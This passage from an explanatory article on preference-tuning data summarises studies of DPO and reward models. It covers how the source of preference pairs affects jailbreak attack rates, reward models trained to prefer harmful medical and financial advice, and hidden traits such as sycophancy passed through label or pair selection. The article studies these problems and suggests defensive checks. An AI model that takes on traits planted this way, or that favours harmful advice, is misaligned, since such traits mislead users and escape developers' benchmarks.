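| A larger open model's | Target's own | 55% |
| GPT-4o's | Target's own | 54% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same pool | 28% |
| Human-chosen response from the dataset | Human-rejected response from the dataset | 26% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same pool | 22% |
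| Target's best | Target's worst | 14% |

When the same experiment used general prompts from UltraFeedback, the source of the preference pairs made almost no difference to average scores on five standard benchmarks. A developer who looked only at those benchmarks would have missed the safety problem.

The DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones and the target model's own were the rejected ones. A simple linear classifier could separate the two almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial differences between the sources, but they could not identify which ones. The attack rate with human-chosen and self-written responses was 51%. It was 49% after matching their lengths, 60% after removing formatting artefacts, and 53% after matching relevance.

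But the worst three rows were also labelled differently from most of the others. A reward model usually picked the chosen and rejected responses from the pools, but in those three rows the label depended only on which model wrote the response, so some of the labels may have been wrong about safety. The comparison between eleven models and the target alone is cleaner because a reward model labelled both, and there the gap is 22% to 14%. Razin and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their refusal experiment, where a model's own pairs weakened its refusals and pairs from other models didn't, so the source of the data is evidently not enough to predict safety.

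The most direct guard against a reward model learning a source's style is to train it on pairs from one source and test it on pairs from another. Puri and Prakash did this when they trained reward models to prefer harmful advice. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote both responses in all 1,000 training pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 799 test pairs. DeepSeek wrote the harmful and sound answers in separate passes to avoid exaggerated contrasts, and gave them similar lengths and amounts of hedging.

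Before training, the Llama-based reward model never scored the harmful response higher on the test pairs. It did so 87.6% of the time after training on medical pairs and 97.6% of the time after training on financial pairs. A control model, trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, scored the harmful response higher only 9.5% of the time. The harmful preference persisted when the writer changed, so it can't have depended only on DeepSeek's style. But the training and test sets used the same method for constructing prompts, which could have left other common cues.

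The reward models' overall scores on RewardBench 2 fell by only about five points, so a developer relying on a public benchmark would have had little warning. A developer with mixed-source data can run a similar test by leaving one source's pairs out of training. It also helps to test the reward model on pairs in which the source that usually loses wrote the better response, because a model that has learned to recognise the sources will get many of those wrong.

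### Hidden signals in the labels

Preference labels can also transmit traits that have no visible connection to the responses. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz et al., 2026) tested this with lists of numbers. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, the student, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy, told that it loved a certain animal, acted as the judge.

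The researchers measured how much the instruction raised the judge's probability for each continuation, compared with a neutral instruction. They marked the continuation with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected. They then trained the student on these pairs and asked it 50 differently worded questions about which of five animals was its favourite.

The crucial control swapped the chosen and rejected responses, which reversed the effect. That wouldn't have happened if the numbers themselves or DPO in general had changed the student's answers. The table shows how DPO changed the preference for the target animal, apparently in percentage points, compared with a control model trained on pairs from an unbiased judge.

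| Animal | Normal labels | Swapped labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The swap worked as expected for cats and lions, but the effect for pandas was negligible. SFT on the chosen number lists produced much smaller differences, between 1.2 and 2.3. A second round of training strengthened the effect with SFT but weakened it with DPO, so the paper's statement that these signals grow over repeated rounds holds only for SFT.

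Magistrali and colleagues attribute the uneven results partly to the model, since earlier work had found weaker hidden transmission in small open models. They report results for only one model size, so the experiment can't show how the effect grows with size. The reported uncertainties cover variation between the 50 questions but not between repeated training runs.

The effect was less reliable when the judge chose between two responses in the ordinary way, by naming the one it preferred. When the instruction was the only source of bias, the student trained on normal labels favoured the animal more than the student trained on swapped labels did on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The researchers describe this as no significant separation, but no effect would give about 50%, so the labels seem to have moved the student in the wrong direction. Results were mixed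 when the judge had been trained to love the animal.

Transmission between *different* models is more worrying for reused preference data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a selection method by Aden-Ali and colleagues. The method gives a teacher model an instruction describing a trait such as sycophancy, then measures how much the instruction increases the teacher's relative preference for the chosen response in each existing pair. It keeps the pairs with the largest increases and does not change their text or labels.

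With OLMo 2 1B as the teacher, DPO on the selected pairs strengthened the trait in the teacher and in four unrelated models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The trait increased more than it did after training on a random subset of the same data. The choice of which pairs to include in a dataset can therefore transfer an unwanted trait, even if every pair looks reasonable.

A developer who has both the filtered dataset and the unfiltered data can train a second copy of the target on an equal number of randomly chosen unfiltered pairs, as a control. They can then compare the two copies on behaviours that the labels weren't supposed to affect, such as sycophancy. An independent judge matters here too, because a judge with the same hidden bias may not count a change in these behaviours as a fault.

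### New kinds of prompts

Preferences learned on one kind of prompt may not carry over to another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. They also trained models on engineering questions and tested them on cooking questions. GPT-5-nano compared the responses with human-written ones.

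The next table gives some of Llama 3.1 8B's win rates on summaries. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a response for scoring above the average of several responses to the same prompt. For the last row, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote new summaries of news articles. The researchers marked the new summaries as chosen and the original human summaries as rejected, a shortcut called pseudo-labelling.

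| Preference training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| PPO on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| DPO on Reddit, after SFT on both kinds of text | 87.7% | 68.5% |
| DPO on pseudo-labelled news | 95.8% | 78.5% |

In a DPO run by Karouzos and colleagues, the win rate rose 45 points above the base model's on Reddit and 42 points on news, so most of the improvement carried over to news. They conclude that DPO generalises poorly because its win rate is 31.8 points lower on news than on Reddit, but the base model already had a gap of 29 points, and DPO's win rate on news is about the same as those of PPO and GRPO.

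That success wasn't consistent. Another DPO run used the same Reddit pairs but differed in whether SFT came first. It gained 40 points on Reddit but only 22 on news. For OLMo 3 7B, DPO on Reddit alone barely changed either win rate. For the question-answering models, most gaps between engineering and cooking were below eight points.

Pseudo-labelling gave the highest win rates on news, and a tenth of the data worked about as well as all of it. But the test favoured this method because it compared the model's summaries with human ones, the kind of text labelled as rejected in training.

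The gains also came with a large loss of variety. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each text and measured how much their meanings differed, as one minus the average similarity of their embeddings. This figure was 0.23 after ordinary DPO, but only 0.06 to 0.07 after DPO and similar methods with pseudo-labelling. Consistency may be welcome in summaries, but a creative-writing assistant that gave every user nearly the same story would be much less useful. Win rates don't measure variety, because the judge sees only one response from each model at a time.

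Judges can also fail to notice when an answer's style doesn't suit the subject. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained on engineering questions explained how the vegetables help manage fat, smoke and fire risk, and barely mentioned flavour. The researchers found that automated judges often rated such answers as helpful. A developer moving old preferences to a new subject should have someone who knows that subject read a sample of the answers.
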